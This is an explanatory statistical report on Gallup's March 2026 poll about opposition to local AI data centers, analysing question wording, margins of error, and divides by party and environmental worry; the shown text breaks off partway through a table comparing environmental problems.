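# Party, environmental and demographic divides in Gallup's 2026 poll on AI data centers

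## What did Gallup ask, and how precise are the answers?

An AI data center is a large building full of computers that train and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems. It uses a lot of land and electricity, and it needs water for cooling. Residents in many parts of the United States have fought plans to build one near them. In March 2026 Gallup, an American polling company, asked for the first time whether people would favor or oppose an AI data center in their area, and 71 percent were opposed. *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026), the article in which Gallup announced the result on May 13, points to the local resistance and to concern about the environment and electric bills.

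Opposition was stronger in some groups than in others. For example, 56% of Democrats were strongly opposed, compared with 39% of Republicans. To judge whether such a gap is real or an accident of who answered the phone, readers need to know how Gallup chose its respondents and how many it had in each group. To interpret the gap, they also need to know how Gallup worded the question.

### The question and the overall result

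Gallup's interviewers asked, "Overall, would you strongly favor, somewhat favor, somewhat oppose ..." Gallup (2026) published the answers in a topline, a document that lists each question with its results.

| Answer | Share of U.S. adults |
|---|---|
| Strongly favor | 7% |
| Somewhat favor | 20% |
| Somewhat oppose | 23% |
| Strongly oppose | 48% |
| No opinion | 3% |

The shares add up to 101% because Gallup rounded each one to a whole number. Strong opposition refers to the 48% who answered "strongly oppose". Total opposition is 71%, which also includes the 23% who answered "somewhat oppose".

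The interviewers gave no distance for "in your area", so some respondents may have pictured a data center on their street and others one in the next county. Most were also reacting to a hypothetical data center, with no site, size, owner or tax agreement to judge. Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026) reports a survey by Milltown Partners, a consulting firm that advises AI companies, in which only a small fraction of opponents lived near a data center. Jones may be right to call the prevailing attitude "not in my backyard", but the topline contains no matching question about data centers elsewhere in the country, so the results don't distinguish people who would accept one in another state from people who want none built anywhere.

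The closing phrase of Gallup's question mentions only artificial intelligence, although data centers also do other work. When Pew Research Center (2026) asked 8,512 adults about data centers in January, it described them as buildings whose equipment powers streaming services and online banking as well as AI. Gallup's respondents could say no because they disliked the building or because they disliked AI, and some of the opponents whom Gallup later asked for their reasons named AI itself.

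Many respondents probably knew little about the subject. In Pew's survey, 25% had heard or read a lot about data centers and 50% a little, which leaves about a quarter who had heard nothing or gave no answer. Yet only 3% of Gallup's respondents offered no opinion. Gallup's four answers included no middle position, so people with a faint leaning had to pick a side. In a spring survey that let people choose "neither", 49% were opposed, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply*. Gallup's 71% is best read as the share who oppose a data center when a caller asks them to choose. The 48% is a better guide to how many hold that view firmly.

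Gallup modeled the wording on a question about nuclear power plants that it has asked on and off since 2001. In the March survey, 53% opposed a nuclear plant in their area, 18 percentage points fewer than opposed a data center. Both questions have the same four answers and include the words "in your area", but each also includes the building's purpose. For the nuclear plant, the wording is "as one of the ways to provide electricity for the U.S." Nearly everyone uses electricity, while many people see no use for more AI, so the 18-point gap reflects opinions of electricity and AI as well as of the two kinds of building.

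Respondents tend to judge the second of two similar items against the first. Someone who has just opposed a nuclear plant may find a data center harmless by comparison, or may keep opposing. Gallup therefore rotated the two questions, so some people heard the data center question first and others the nuclear one. Rotation spreads the order effect over both questions but does not remove it. The topline does not give separate figures for the two orders.

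Rotating questions could not remove any influence from the rest of the interview, which was Gallup's yearly survey on the environment. Interviewers had already asked how much respondents worried about each of a list of "environmental problems", including the environmental impact of AI data centers. The question numbering in another release from the same survey (Gallup, 2026) shows that respondents were also asked, shortly before the nuclear and data center pair, whether the country should put more or less emphasis on coal, oil, gas, wind, solar and nuclear power. Respondents had therefore been thinking about pollution and energy before they heard the data center question. That could have raised opposition, or tied it more closely to environmental worry than it would be in a survey about jobs. Measuring the effect would require a second sample that hears the question without the earlier ones.

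### The March telephone survey

Gallup interviewed 1,000 adults by telephone between March 2 and March 18, 2026, in all 50 states and the District of Columbia. It used random digit dialing, in which a computer generates numbers at random, so unlisted numbers can be called too. Gallup set minimum quotas of 80% cell phone interviews and 20% landline interviews, with further minimum quotas by time zone within each region. Because a household may share a landline, interviewers calling landlines asked for the adult with the next birthday, to avoid overrepresenting the people who usually answer. People who mainly speak Spanish could answer in Spanish.

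Such a sample never matches the population exactly. Some people are harder to reach, some hang up, and a person with both a landline and a cell phone has two chances of getting a call. Gallup corrects for this by weighting, which means counting some respondents as more than one person and others as less. For example, if adults under 35 make up 30% of the population but only 15% of respondents, each of them gets a weight of 2 and everyone else gets about 0.82, so young adults make up 30% of the weighted sample. Gallup weights by sex, age, race, Hispanic ethnicity, education, region, population density, type of phone service and party identification. Most of the population figures it uses come from government statistics, such as the census and the Current Population Survey, a large monthly survey of households.

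There is no such official figure for party identification, and pollsters have long disagreed about weighting to it. *Just Weight! The Case for Dynamic Party Identification Weighting* (2006) noted that Gallup and nearly every other major polling organization then opposed the practice because party identification is a political attitude that can change, whereas age and race provide fixed targets. In an older article, Gallup argued that swings in party identification between polls might reflect real change or the influence of earlier questions in the interview as easily as an unlucky sample. Gallup now weights to party identification, using the average of its three most recent polls as the target. The 2006 article recommended a moving target of this kind. The Fox News poll does not weight to party.

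The choice makes little difference for the data center question. If the weighting had shifted 5% of the sample from Republicans to Democrats, strong opposition in the whole sample would have risen by 0.05 × 17 points, or less than one point. The percentages within each party would hardly have moved, since this step mostly changes how much each party counts toward the total.

### The April web survey

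Gallup asked a different group of people for their reasons in a separate survey in April. *Americans do not want AI data centers in their backyards* (Bonifield, 2026) reports a sample of 2,054 adults, all members of the Gallup Panel. Respondents wrote their reasons online in their own words, and Gallup then sorted the replies into categories.

The panel is a standing pool of about 100,000 people who have agreed to take surveys. Gallup recruits them by calling random phone numbers or writing to random addresses. Many online polls instead use "opt-in" panels, where people sign themselves up and, as Gallup points out, nobody knows how likely any given person was to be in the sample. Gallup can email web surveys to about 80,000 of its panel members. A web-only survey leaves out the rest, including people without internet access, whom Gallup can invite by mail to other surveys, according to Gallup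 (2022).

Comparing the April reasons with the March percentages requires some care because telephone and web surveys can produce different answers to the same question. This is partly because reading a list of choices differs from hearing one, and partly because a live interviewer may make people more guarded. Gallup has run its monthly surveys in both forms since 2021 to measure these "mode effects", and found them large enough on many of its long-running questions that it has kept the series on the telephone. The April reasons are evidence of what opponents and supporters in general have in mind, not of why the particular 1,000 people behind the 71% answered as they did.

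### The margin of error of one percentage

A different 1,000 people would have given a slightly different result. The margin of error is the range around a survey figure that allows for this chance variation. Gallup puts it at ±4 percentage points for the March sample, at the 95% confidence level. This means that if Gallup drew many samples in the same way and put the range around each result, about 95 in 100 of those ranges would contain the figure for all adults.

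The formula for a single percentage is:

margin of error = 1.96 × √( D × p × (1 − p) ÷ n )

Here p is the percentage written as a decimal, n is the number of people who answered, and 1.96 is the number of standard errors on either side of the middle that contains 95% of a normal curve. D is the design effect, the factor by which weighting increases the variance of the result. The variance increases because a sample in which some people count double and others count as less than one behaves like a smaller sample. A common approximation for D is the average of the squared weights divided by the square of the average weight. In the young adults example above, correcting for age alone gives 0.15 × 2² + 0.85 × 0.82², or about 1.18.

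Gallup does not publish its design effect, but we can estimate it from the reported margin of ±4 points. With n = 1,000, no design effect (D = 1) and p = 0.5, which produces the widest margin, the formula gives ±3.1 points. Variance is proportional to the square of the margin, so the design effect is (4 ÷ 3.1)², or about 1.7. Gallup rounds its margins to whole points, so the unrounded margin could be anywhere from 3.5 to 4.5, and the design effect from 1.3 to 2.1.

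Other published margins help narrow down the design effect. Gallup gives ±6 points for each half of the March sample, 500 people, which requires a design effect of at least about 1.6. Its April telephone survey on personal finances had the same design, and Gallup (2026) also published margins for groups within that sample: ±8 for 254 people who did not own their homes, ±6 for 401 retirees, and ±5 for 710 homeowners. A single design effect would have to be between about 1.6 and 1.8 to reproduce the rounded margins for all the groups and half-samples in that survey. So 1.7 is a sound working value, which means that Gallup's 1,000 interviews carry about as much information as 590 would in a sample that needed no weighting.

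The margin of error shrinks as a percentage moves away from 50%. With a design effect of 1.7, it is ±4.0 points for the 48% strongly opposed, ±3.7 for the 71% opposed overall and ±2.1 for the 7% strongly in favor. The poll clearly shows a national majority against local data centers, as the question was worded.

The margins of error for the April survey are rougher estimates, because its design effect and number of opponents are both unknown. If its 2,054 panel members split as the March sample did, about 1,460 were opponents and 550 were supporters. With the same design effect of 1.7, the margin for a percentage near 50% would be a little over 3 points among opponents and a little over 5 among supporters.

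### Comparing two groups

Gallup's topline also contains crosstabs, tables that break down the answers to a question by group. The columns cover men and women, white and non-white adults, three age bands, three levels of education, three levels of household income, and Republicans, independents and Democrats. "Independents" includes everyone who identifies as neither Republican nor Democrat, even those who lean toward one party. Each column is based on only part of the 1,000 interviews, so its margin of error is wider than ±4 percentage points.

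A difference between two groups has a margin of its own, which takes in the uncertainty of both:

margin of the difference = 1.96 × √( D × [ p₁ × (1 − p₁) ÷ n₁ + p₂ × (1 − p₂) ÷ n₂ ] )

The subscripts mark the first and second groups. You can get the same result by squaring the two groups' margins of error, adding the squares and taking the square root. Adding the margins themselves makes the threshold for a real gap too high, and using the ±4 for the whole sample makes it much too low.

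The crosstabs do not state how many people are in each column, so a test of the party gap has to start from an assumption. In Gallup's *New High of 45% in U.S. Identify as Political Independents* (2026), the averages for 2025 are 27% Democrats, 27% Republicans and 45% independents. Assume, then, that 270 Democrats and 270 Republicans were among the 1,000. For percentages near 50% the sum runs as follows:

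- 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 270 = 0.000926 for each group, and 0.00185 for the two together
- 0.00185 × 1.7 = 0.00315, for the design effect
- √0.00315 = 0.056, the standard error of the difference
- 0.056 × 1.96 = 0.11, or 11 percentage points

A gap between two such groups must be roughly 10 or 11 points to exceed sampling error, and about 10 when the percentages are near 70%, as they are for total opposition. For two groups of 500, about the number of men and of women in the poll, 7 or 8 points are enough. The table repeats the calculation for several group sizes, using a design effect of 1.7.

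| People in each group | Margin for one percentage near 50% | Gap needed near 50% | Gap needed near 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | ±8.1 | 11.4 | 10.5 |
| 270 | ±7.8 | 11.0 | 10.1 |
| 330 | ±7.0 | 9.9 | 9.1 |
| 500 | ±5.7 | 8.1 | 7.4 |

The threshold depends little on the assumption of 270 people in each party. Gallup's averages for the first quarter of 2026, in ABC News' *Fewer Americans calling themselves Republicans or Republican-leaning independents since 2015* (2026), were 30% Democrats, 25% Republicans and 43% independents. Groups of 300 and 250 give a threshold of 10.9 points near 50%, which is almost the same. These shares are weighted, so the number of people Gallup actually interviewed in each party may have been somewhat different. For comparisons between about 430 independents and 270 members of a party, the threshold is about 10 points.

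The AP-NORC Center (2026) does print its group sizes, so its poll provides a check. It interviewed 1,150 adults in the same month and reports margins of error of ±6.7 points for 377 Republicans and ±5.9 for 534 Democrats. Together, these give a margin of about 9 points for the difference between the parties. This threshold is lower than Gallup's because the center counts people who lean toward a party with that party, which makes both groups bigger.

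The margin of error for the comparison with nuclear plants is calculated differently because the same 1,000 people answered both questions. It depends on how many people gave different answers to the two. Even if the opponents of data centers and the opponents of nuclear plants overlapped as little as the percentages allow, the margin would be about 7 points, well below the 18-point difference.

Two groups may differ even when the gap between them falls below the threshold. If the true difference between Democrats and Republicans on some question were 8 points, surveys with 270 people in each group would show a gap of 11 or more only about three times in ten. Making many comparisons creates the opposite risk of finding differences that don't exist. Gallup's crosstab allows 14 comparisons between groups of the same kind, such as young and middle-aged adults. At the 95% level, chance alone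 produces a "significant" gap in one of every 20 comparisons where no real difference exists. If the 14 comparisons were independent and no real differences existed, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 50%. A gap that barely clears the threshold is therefore weak evidence unless another survey supports it. Rounding adds to the uncertainty, because the difference between two whole-number percentages can be off by as much as a point.

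## How do Democrats, independents and Republicans differ?

Most people in every party oppose an AI data center in their area. About three in four Democrats and independents do, compared with 63% of Republicans. The parties are further apart on strong opposition. The table's figures come from the party columns of Gallup's topline.

| Answer | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
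| Strongly favor | 4% | 7% | 9% |
| Somewhat favor | 19% | 17% | 25% |
| Somewhat oppose | 19% | 26% | 24% |
| Strongly oppose | 56% | 48% | 39% |
| No opinion | 2% | 2% | 3% |
| Total support | 23% | 24% | 34% |
| Total opposition | 75% | 74% | 63% |

Few people in any party strongly favor having a data center nearby. Strong opponents outnumber strong supporters by 14 to one among Democrats and by more than four to one even among Republicans.

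### Direction and intensity

Democrats and Republicans are 12 percentage points apart on total opposition and 17 points apart on strong opposition, so they differ more in how strongly they oppose AI data centers than in whether they oppose them.

Among people who oppose a data center, Democrats are also the most likely to oppose it strongly. The share who are strongly opposed is about 75% for Democrats (56 ÷ 75), 65% for independents and 62% for Republicans. This could matter in a local dispute, because people with strong views are more likely to attend a hearing or join a lawsuit. Jones expects the intensity of opposition to lead to activism and legal challenges.

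Independents oppose and support AI data centers at almost the same rates as Democrats, but they are less likely to be strongly opposed. Their rate of strong opposition is about halfway between those of Democrats and Republicans.

Many independents usually side with one party, so it would be unsurprising for their level of opposition to fall between those of Democrats and Republicans. In Gallup's 2025 averages, as the television station KGUN 9 reported them, 20% of adults were independents who leaned Democratic, 15% were independents who leaned Republican, and 10% leaned neither way. If the leaners had answered the data center question exactly as party members did, nearly 90% of the remaining independents would have to be opposed for the whole group to reach 74%. It seems more likely that independents who lean Republican are more opposed than people who call themselves Republicans. This is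 only a guess, because Gallup's table does not separate the leaners and the margin of error for independents is about 5 points.

### Which party gaps exceed sampling error?

The 17-point gap between Democrats and Republicans in strong opposition is well above the roughly 11 points needed to conclude that the groups differ. The true gap is probably between 6 and 28 points. If the two parties did not differ, a survey of this size would show a gap this large about once in 500 times, which is rare enough to count as a real difference even after allowing for the 14 comparisons in Gallup's crosstab.

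The 12-point gap in total opposition between Democrats and Republicans is only slightly larger than its margin of error of about 10 points. If the parties did not differ, chance would produce a gap this large about once in 50 times, which is too often to pass a test that allows for 14 comparisons. Each party's total is also the sum of two rounded percentages, so the unrounded gap could be as small as 10 points. Republicans are probably less opposed than Democrats, but the difference could be very small.

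| Comparison | Strong opposition: gap | Margin | Total opposition: gap | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats and Republicans | 17 | ±11 | 12 | ±10 |
| Independents and Republicans | 9 | ±10 | 11 | ±9 |
| Democrats and independents | 8 | ±10 | 1 | ±9 |

Independents differ from Republicans on total opposition, though again by only slightly more than sampling error. On strong opposition, their differences from both parties are within sampling error. The survey is too small to show whether independents are halfway between the parties or closer to one.

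The finding that the parties differ more in intensity than in direction is also less certain than the 17-point gap in strong opposition. That gap is 5 points wider than the gap in overall opposition because 24% of Republicans and 19% of Democrats chose "somewhat oppose". The 5-point difference has a margin of error of about 9 points, so it could easily be chance. Among opponents only, 75% of Democrats and 62% of Republicans are strongly opposed. This is slightly better evidence, because the 13-point gap just exceeds its margin of about 12 points.

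### A similar gap over nuclear plants

Gallup's question about a local nuclear power plant divided the parties in much the same way. In all, 57% of Democrats, 54% of independents and 43% of Republicans opposed a plant. The share strongly opposed was 42% among Democrats and 26% among Republicans.

Each group was more opposed to a data center than to a nuclear plant, by 18 points among Democrats and 20 points among both independents and Republicans. The party gap is therefore similar for both kinds of project, and may have little to do with data centers in particular. Republicans could be more willing to accept large industrial projects, or could have more trust in the companies that build them.

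### Worry and the president's party

One possible explanation is that people worry less about national problems when their own party holds the presidency. Donald Trump, a Republican, was president during the survey, so Republicans may have been less worried about data centers than usual and Democrats more worried.

Gallup has good evidence of this pattern on other subjects. Every March it asks how much people worry about various national issues. In 2022, when the Democrat Joe Biden was president and gas prices were rising, 66% of Republicans and 28% of Democrats worried "a great deal" about the availability and affordability of energy. In March 2026, Gallup's *U.S. Energy Concerns Not Spiking in War's Early Stages* reported 23% of Republicans and 46% of Democrats. Prices were rising then too, because the United States and Israel had attacked Iran two days before the interviews began. The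 gap between the parties had reversed, from 38 points higher among Republicans to 23 points higher among Democrats.

Other issues show the same pattern as energy. Gallup's *Healthcare Reclaims Top Spot Among U.S. Domestic Worries* (2026) averages the share of people who worry "a great deal" across all the issues on its list, which had 16 in 2026.

| Average share worrying "a great deal" | President | Republicans | Democrats |
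|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Biden | 53% | 37% |
| 2025 | Trump, in his second month | 42% | 52% |
| 2026 | Trump | 30% | 51% |

Republicans became less worried in two steps, while nearly all the change among Democrats came in the first weeks of Trump's term. Real events may have contributed to the changes on particular issues. But the change of president probably played a part too, because it's hard to think of other events that would make the country's problems look much smaller to Republicans and much larger to Democrats.

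The effect has become stronger on energy. The average gap between Democrats and Republicans was 9 points between 2001 and 2018, and has been 21 points since 2019. But people still worry about some issues when the president is from their own party. In 2026, 55% of Republicans worried a great deal about illegal immigration, compared with 17% of Democrats.

Answers to Gallup's question about the environmental impact of AI data centers fit the general pattern. In the March survey, 56% of Democrats, 51% of independents and 27% of Republicans worried about it a great deal. The 29-point gap between the parties is somewhat larger than the 21-point gap in average worry over the 16 national issues, though sampling error could explain the difference. Independents are close to Democrats in their average worry over those issues, at 46%, and in their opposition to data centers, as we would expect if Republicans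 were the unusual group because their party was in power.

People can oppose a data center near them without worrying about the country as a whole. The share of Republicans who are strongly opposed is 12 points higher than the share who worry a great deal about data centers' environmental impact. So at least 12% of Republicans are strongly opposed without being that worried, and more are if some of the very worried are not strongly opposed.

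Worry about energy can explain very little of the party gap. Jones reports that 73% of people who worry about energy oppose a data center, compared with 65% of those who don't. If the share of worriers were 23 points higher among Democrats than among Republicans, this 8-point difference would account for only about 2 of the 12 points between the parties (0.23 × 8 ≈ 2). Worry about the environment is more closely tied to opposition and could explain more.

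A direct test would compare party opinion under presidents of different parties. If the explanation is right, Republican opposition should rise and Democratic opposition should fall when a Democrat takes office. Gallup can't make that comparison because it has asked about data centers only once. Its nuclear question can't be used instead, because all the readings in the topline, from 2001 to 2007 and in 2026, come from Republican presidencies.

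A change in president also cannot explain why opinion moved while Trump was in office. Change Research's *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025* (2026) reports online surveys of registered voters in December 2025 and April 2026. Support for building data centers around the country fell from 56% to around 50% among Republicans and from 33% to under 25% among Democrats. The president's party might help explain the gap between the parties, but something else must have lowered support in both.

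### The Trump administration's position

Another explanation is that voters take their views from party leaders. Most people have little time to study data centers, and a politician they trust can give them a quick answer. This would explain the gap in Gallup's survey only if Republican leaders are more favorable to data centers than Democratic leaders are, and voters know it.

Trump clearly supported building AI data centers. His July 2025 executive order, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), made their "rapid and efficient buildout" a priority and directed federal agencies to speed up environmental reviews, offer financial support and make federal land available. It covered data centers that need more than 100 megawatts of new electricity, and related projects such as power lines and gas turbines.

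By early 2026 the administration was also trying to calm fears about electric bills. On March 4, the third day of Gallup's interviewing, Trump brought technology companies to the White House to sign a "ratepayer protection pledge". A ratepayer is anyone who pays an electric bill. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances Energy Affordability with the Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026). They promised to:

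- build, bring or buy the new power supply that their data centers need
- pay for the power lines and other upgrades that deliver the electricity
- negotiate separate rates with utilities and states, and pay them whether or not they use the power
- make backup generators available to the grid in emergencies
- hire and train people from the surrounding communities.

The law firm McDermott, in *7 tech giants pledge to self-supply power for data centers* (2026), describes the pledge as nonbinding. Trump presented it partly as public relations, saying the companies "need some PR help" because people think a data center will raise electricity prices (quoted in Daly, *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium*, 2026).

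Gallup conducted most of its interviews after the signing, so news of the pledge could have reassured some respondents, particularly Republicans. The topline does not break down the answers by date, and Gallup did not ask whether people had heard of the pledge.

### Republican politicians

Many other national Republicans sided with Trump. The White House's *President Trump Secures Historic Commitment to Keep Electricity Costs Down* (2026) quotes House Speaker Mike Johnson and Sen. Jon Husted of Ohio praising the pledge. Vice President JD Vance and Rep. Byron Donalds, then the front-runner for governor of Florida, also backed the administration on AI, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump and DeSantis lock horns in GOP split over AI*.

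Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, was the best-known Republican on the other side. He wanted to curb data center construction, keep its costs off residents' bills and deny it taxpayer subsidies. By April the Florida Legislature had passed a bill on data centers' water use, energy use and location (Mathur and Sharma, 2026, *Data centers are expensive, unpopular*). Sen. Josh Hawley of Missouri worked with a Democrat, Sen. Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut, on a bill to require data centers to find their own power sources (E&E News, *Republicans split on how to legislate on data centers*).

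Some Republican state legislators went further. *Costs, local backlashes cause GOP state legislators to cool* (Larreal, 2026) reports that Republicans were backing or leading bills for a temporary ban in Georgia, Maryland, New York, Oklahoma, Vermont and Virginia. Kendal Sacchieri, a state senator who proposed a three-year pause in Oklahoma, compared data centers to the green energy projects her party usually opposes, arguing that both take up land and taxpayers' money.

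Republican legislators had good reason to listen to local complaints. The Texas Tribune (2026) found that nearly 60% of the data centers planned or under construction in Texas were in state House districts that voted for Trump and elected a Republican representative in 2024.

### Democratic politicians

Democrats had no common position. By January, Sen. Bernie Sanders of Vermont, an independent who caucuses with them, had proposed a national moratorium. That month, Michigan Public's *People are protesting AI data centers, and it's scrambling political lines* (2026) described opposition to data centers in both parties. On March 25, a week after Gallup finished its interviews, Sanders and Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York introduced a bill to pause new data centers until national safeguards were in place for workers, consumers and the environment.

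Most lawmakers in both parties rejected a federal moratorium, Daly reports. Sen. John Fetterman of Pennsylvania, a Democrat, said he refused to help hand China the lead in AI. Sen. Mark Warner of Virginia, also a Democrat, called a moratorium "idiocy", according to Deseret News (2026).

Several Democratic governors had spent years attracting data centers. Axios' *Top '28 Dems retreat on AI* (2026) describes how JB Pritzker of Illinois, Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania and Wes Moore of Maryland changed their tone in February, though none of their steps amounted to a ban. Pritzker proposed a two-year halt to the tax breaks he had signed into law in 2019. Shapiro, who had declared his state "all in on AI" the year before, called for more oversight. Moore set out guidelines data centers would have to meet to win his support.

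The disagreement continued through the spring. Maine's Democratic legislature passed an 18-month moratorium, but Gov. Janet Mills, also a Democrat, vetoed it because she wanted an exception for projects that would bring jobs and other economic benefits. Some progressive Democrats criticized Michigan Gov. Gretchen Whitmer for attending the groundbreaking for a $16 billion data center campus in her state. *Democratic governors chafe as calls grow louder to reject data centers* (Tamborrino, Marshall and colleagues, 2026) describes both disputes.

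### Did voters follow their leaders?

Gallup's results only partly match the positions of party leaders. President Trump strongly favored building data centers, and Republicans were the least opposed of the three groups, but 63% of them still opposed a data center in their area. Trump may have persuaded some of his voters or kept them from becoming more strongly opposed.

Democrats were the most strongly opposed. Their leaders disagreed with one another, so Democrats could not have been following a single party line. They may have been reacting against Trump, who supports data centers.

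A poll for Politico offers some evidence of such a reaction. Public First, a London polling company, surveyed 2,093 adults online in January. When the question mentioned only a plan to build more data centers in the United States, 61% of Trump's 2024 voters and 49% of Kamala Harris's were in favor. When another question described a push by Trump to develop AI models by building data centers, support among Harris voters was only 28%, as Plautz and Marshall (2026) report in *What do people know about data centers?*.

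The second question added both Trump and AI, so we can't tell from the 21-point drop how much each one mattered. Barry Rabe, a public policy professor whom Plautz and Marshall interviewed, thought both labels had hurt support. He thought Trump's name mattered more because the drop was concentrated among Democrats and undecided voters. Gallup's question mentioned AI but not Trump. Some respondents may have thought of him anyway, but Gallup has no record of how many.

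The same poll found a large difference among Trump's own voters. A copy of Politico's *Data centers are a growing political issue* (2026) gives the shares who supported a new data center in their local area:

| Group | Support for a local data center |
|---|---|
| Trump voters who call themselves "MAGA Republicans" | 55% |
| Other Trump voters | 38% |
| Harris voters | 36% |

People who adopt the MAGA label, from Trump's slogan "Make America Great Again", tend to be his firmest supporters and are the voters most likely to follow his lead. The other Trump voters hardly differed from Harris voters, so the figures fit the idea that Trump's position influences voters. However, MAGA and other Trump voters may also differ in where they live, how they feel about technology companies or how much they know about data centers. The poll did not test whether Trump's support had changed anyone's mind.

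A pollster could test this more directly by telling a randomly chosen half of respondents that Trump supports data centers, then asking everyone the same question. Any difference between the two halves larger than sampling error would come from the mention of Trump. A similar test could use DeSantis or Sanders. Gallup asked everyone the same question without such an experiment, so its party gap could come from leaders' influence, differences in worry, or older disagreements about business and the environment.

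Voters may also influence leaders. The governors who changed their tone in February did so after residents complained about data centers and electric bills. Democratic politicians might have reason to be cautious. In Politico's poll, 20% of Democrats said they would be less likely to back a Democratic candidate who supported a data center, while only 7% would be less likely to back one who opposed it. In Festus, Missouri, four city council members had already lost their seats over their support for a $6 billion data center, according to Mathur and Sharma.

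Republican politicians also changed their messages, stressing the benefits of data centers until they turned negative in early 2026, according to FlowingData's summary of a Washington Post analysis of politicians' newsletters and social media posts. By August, Republicans in Texas, Michigan and Florida were quickly changing their positions because polls showed how unpopular data centers had become, as Elliott (2026) reports in *The GOP'S Data Center Panic*. Trump was still campaigning for construction at the end of that month, according to Axios' *Let data reign* (2026). Republican candidates would have had little reason to move away from him if their voters had adopted his view.

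## How much does worry about the environment matter?

Worry about the environment divides Americans over AI data centers more sharply than party does. Jones reports that 78% of people who worry about the quality of the environment oppose a data center in their area, compared with 52% of those who don't worry. This 26-percentage-point gap is the widest that Gallup published on the question, and more than twice the 12-point gap in total opposition between Democrats and Republicans.

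Worry about the availability and affordability of energy makes much less difference. Opposition is 73% among the worried and 65% among the rest, a gap of 8 points. The gap may be small because "energy" also covers gasoline and heating fuel, and gas prices were rising during the survey. Someone worried only about gas prices would count as worried about energy without having any view on higher electric bills, a common complaint about data centers.

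### Who counts as worried?

Gallup let respondents say that they worried "a great deal", "a fair amount", "only a little" or "not at all". Jones does not say which of these answers put a person in the worried group, but the size of the group gives it away. National opposition has to equal the average of the two groups' opposition, with each group counted according to its size. If w is the share of adults who are worried:

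78w + 52(1 − w) = 71

26w = 19

w ≈ 0.73

So about 73% of adults were in the worried group. Because Gallup rounded all three percentages, the true share could be from 69% to 77%.

In March 2025, Gallup found that 43% of respondents worried a great deal about the quality of the environment and 29% worried a fair amount, for a total of 72%. The combined share has been between 62% and 77% in every reading since 2001.

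People who worry a great deal about the environment are too few to make up the whole worried group. In March 2026 they were between 43% and 51% of adults, judging by where the environment ranked among the 16 national issues on Gallup's list. If only they counted as worried, opposition rates of 78% among the worried and 52% among everyone else would put national opposition at 63% to 65%, well below the reported 71%.

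The energy question can be used to check the method because Gallup published all the answers for 2026: 35% worried a great deal, 35% a fair amount, 21% only a little and 8% not at all. If the worried are the 70% who gave either of the top two answers, national opposition should be 0.70 × 73 + 0.30 × 65, or 70.6%, which rounds to the correct 71%. Counting only the 35% who worried a great deal would give 68%.

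The label "not worried" is loose because it includes people who worry a little about the environment. They probably outnumber those who don't worry at all, as they did in 2025, by 17% to 10%.

### Are the gaps larger than sampling error?

If 73% of the sample was worried about the environment, Gallup's 1,000 respondents included about 730 worried people and 270 others. With the design effect of 1.7 estimated earlier, the 26-point gap between the two groups has a margin of error of about 9 points. The true gap is probably between 17 and 35 points, so chance is unlikely to explain it.

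The energy gap is much less certain. It is about 8 points, and so is its margin of error. If worry about energy had no connection with opposition, a poll of this size would still show a gap this large about once in 17 times. People who worry about energy may be somewhat more opposed than others, but Gallup's survey can't establish whether they are.

The environment gap is 18 points wider than the energy gap. Even if the two gaps came from separate samples, the margin of error for that difference would be only about 12 points, so worry about the environment seems to be more closely connected with opposition. The environment gap is also 14 points wider than the party gap, but that is only just more than the margin of error of roughly 13 points.

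### Opposition among the unworried

Among people who don't worry about the environment, 52% oppose a data center. The margin of error is about 8 points, so the true figure could be slightly below half. Still, even in this group, more respondents opposed a data center than supported one.

Combining the opposition rates with the estimated size of each group shows who the opponents are:

| Group | Opposed | Not opposed | All |
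|---|---|---|---|
| Worried about the environment | 57% | 16% | 73% |
| Not worried | 14% | 13% | 27% |
| All adults | 71% | 29% | 100% |

Worry about the environment is a poor guide to a person's view of data centers, because most people on both sides are worried. More than half of the people who favor a data center or have no opinion worry about the environment, and about one opponent in five does not.

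Republicans show that people can oppose data centers without making the environment a high priority. In the same March survey, 58% of adults wanted to protect the environment even at the risk of curbing economic growth, and 57% preferred protecting it to developing energy supplies. Majorities of Republicans chose growth and energy instead, according to Gallup's *Americans' Rating of Environment Hits New Low*. Yet 63% of Republicans oppose a local data center. If more than half of Republicans put growth first, at least 13% must hold both views. The real share is probably a good deal higher, since 13% assumes the smallest possible overlap. These people could oppose a project because of bills, traffic or a dislike of AI, even if they had no environmental concerns about it.

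### Worry about data centers' environmental impact

Gallup also asked how much people worried about "the environmental impact of artificial intelligence, or AI, data centers". Nationally, 46% worried a great deal and 24% a fair amount. In Gallup's topline, Republicans' answers differed widely from everyone else's.

| Worry about data centers' environmental impact | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
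|---|---|---|---|
| A great deal | 56% | 51% | 27% |
| A fair amount | 24% | 20% | 32% |
| Only a little | 12% | 17% | 20% |
| Not at all | 8% | 10% | 20% |
| No opinion | 0% | 2% | 1% |

The share who worry a great deal is 29 points higher among Democrats than among Republicans, with a margin of error of about 10 points for that gap. The 5-point difference between Democrats and independents is within sampling error. Most Republicans worry at least a fair amount, but they are the only group in which more people answer "a fair amount" than "a great deal".

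Eighty percent of Democrats, 71% of independents and 59% of Republicans chose one of the top two answers. Similar shares of each group oppose a data center (75%, 74% and 63%). Jones notes the same resemblance in the national figures.

Gallup found that 70% of adults are worried and 71% are opposed, but the two groups may overlap only partly. The share of adults who are both could be anything from 41% to 70%. Breaking down opposition by answers to this question would narrow that range, but among the worry questions, Gallup did so only for those about environmental quality and energy.

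Democrats are 21 points more likely than Republicans to worry at least a fair amount about data centers' environmental impact. For this worry to account for the whole 12-point party gap in opposition, worried people would have to be about 57 points (12 ÷ 0.21) more likely to oppose data centers than unworried people. Roughly 88% of the worried and 31% of the rest would then be opposed. A gap that large is possible, since the question is about data centers themselves, but it would be more than twice the one Gallup found for worry about the environment in general.

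### Data centers compared with other environmental problems

Data centers were one of eight environmental problems on Gallup's list. UPI's *Gallup poll* gives the share of people nationally who worried a great deal about six of them, and Gallup's article gives the figures for the other two.

| Problem | Worry a great deal |
|---|---|
| Pollution of drinking water | 56% |
| Supply of fresh water for household needs | 53% |
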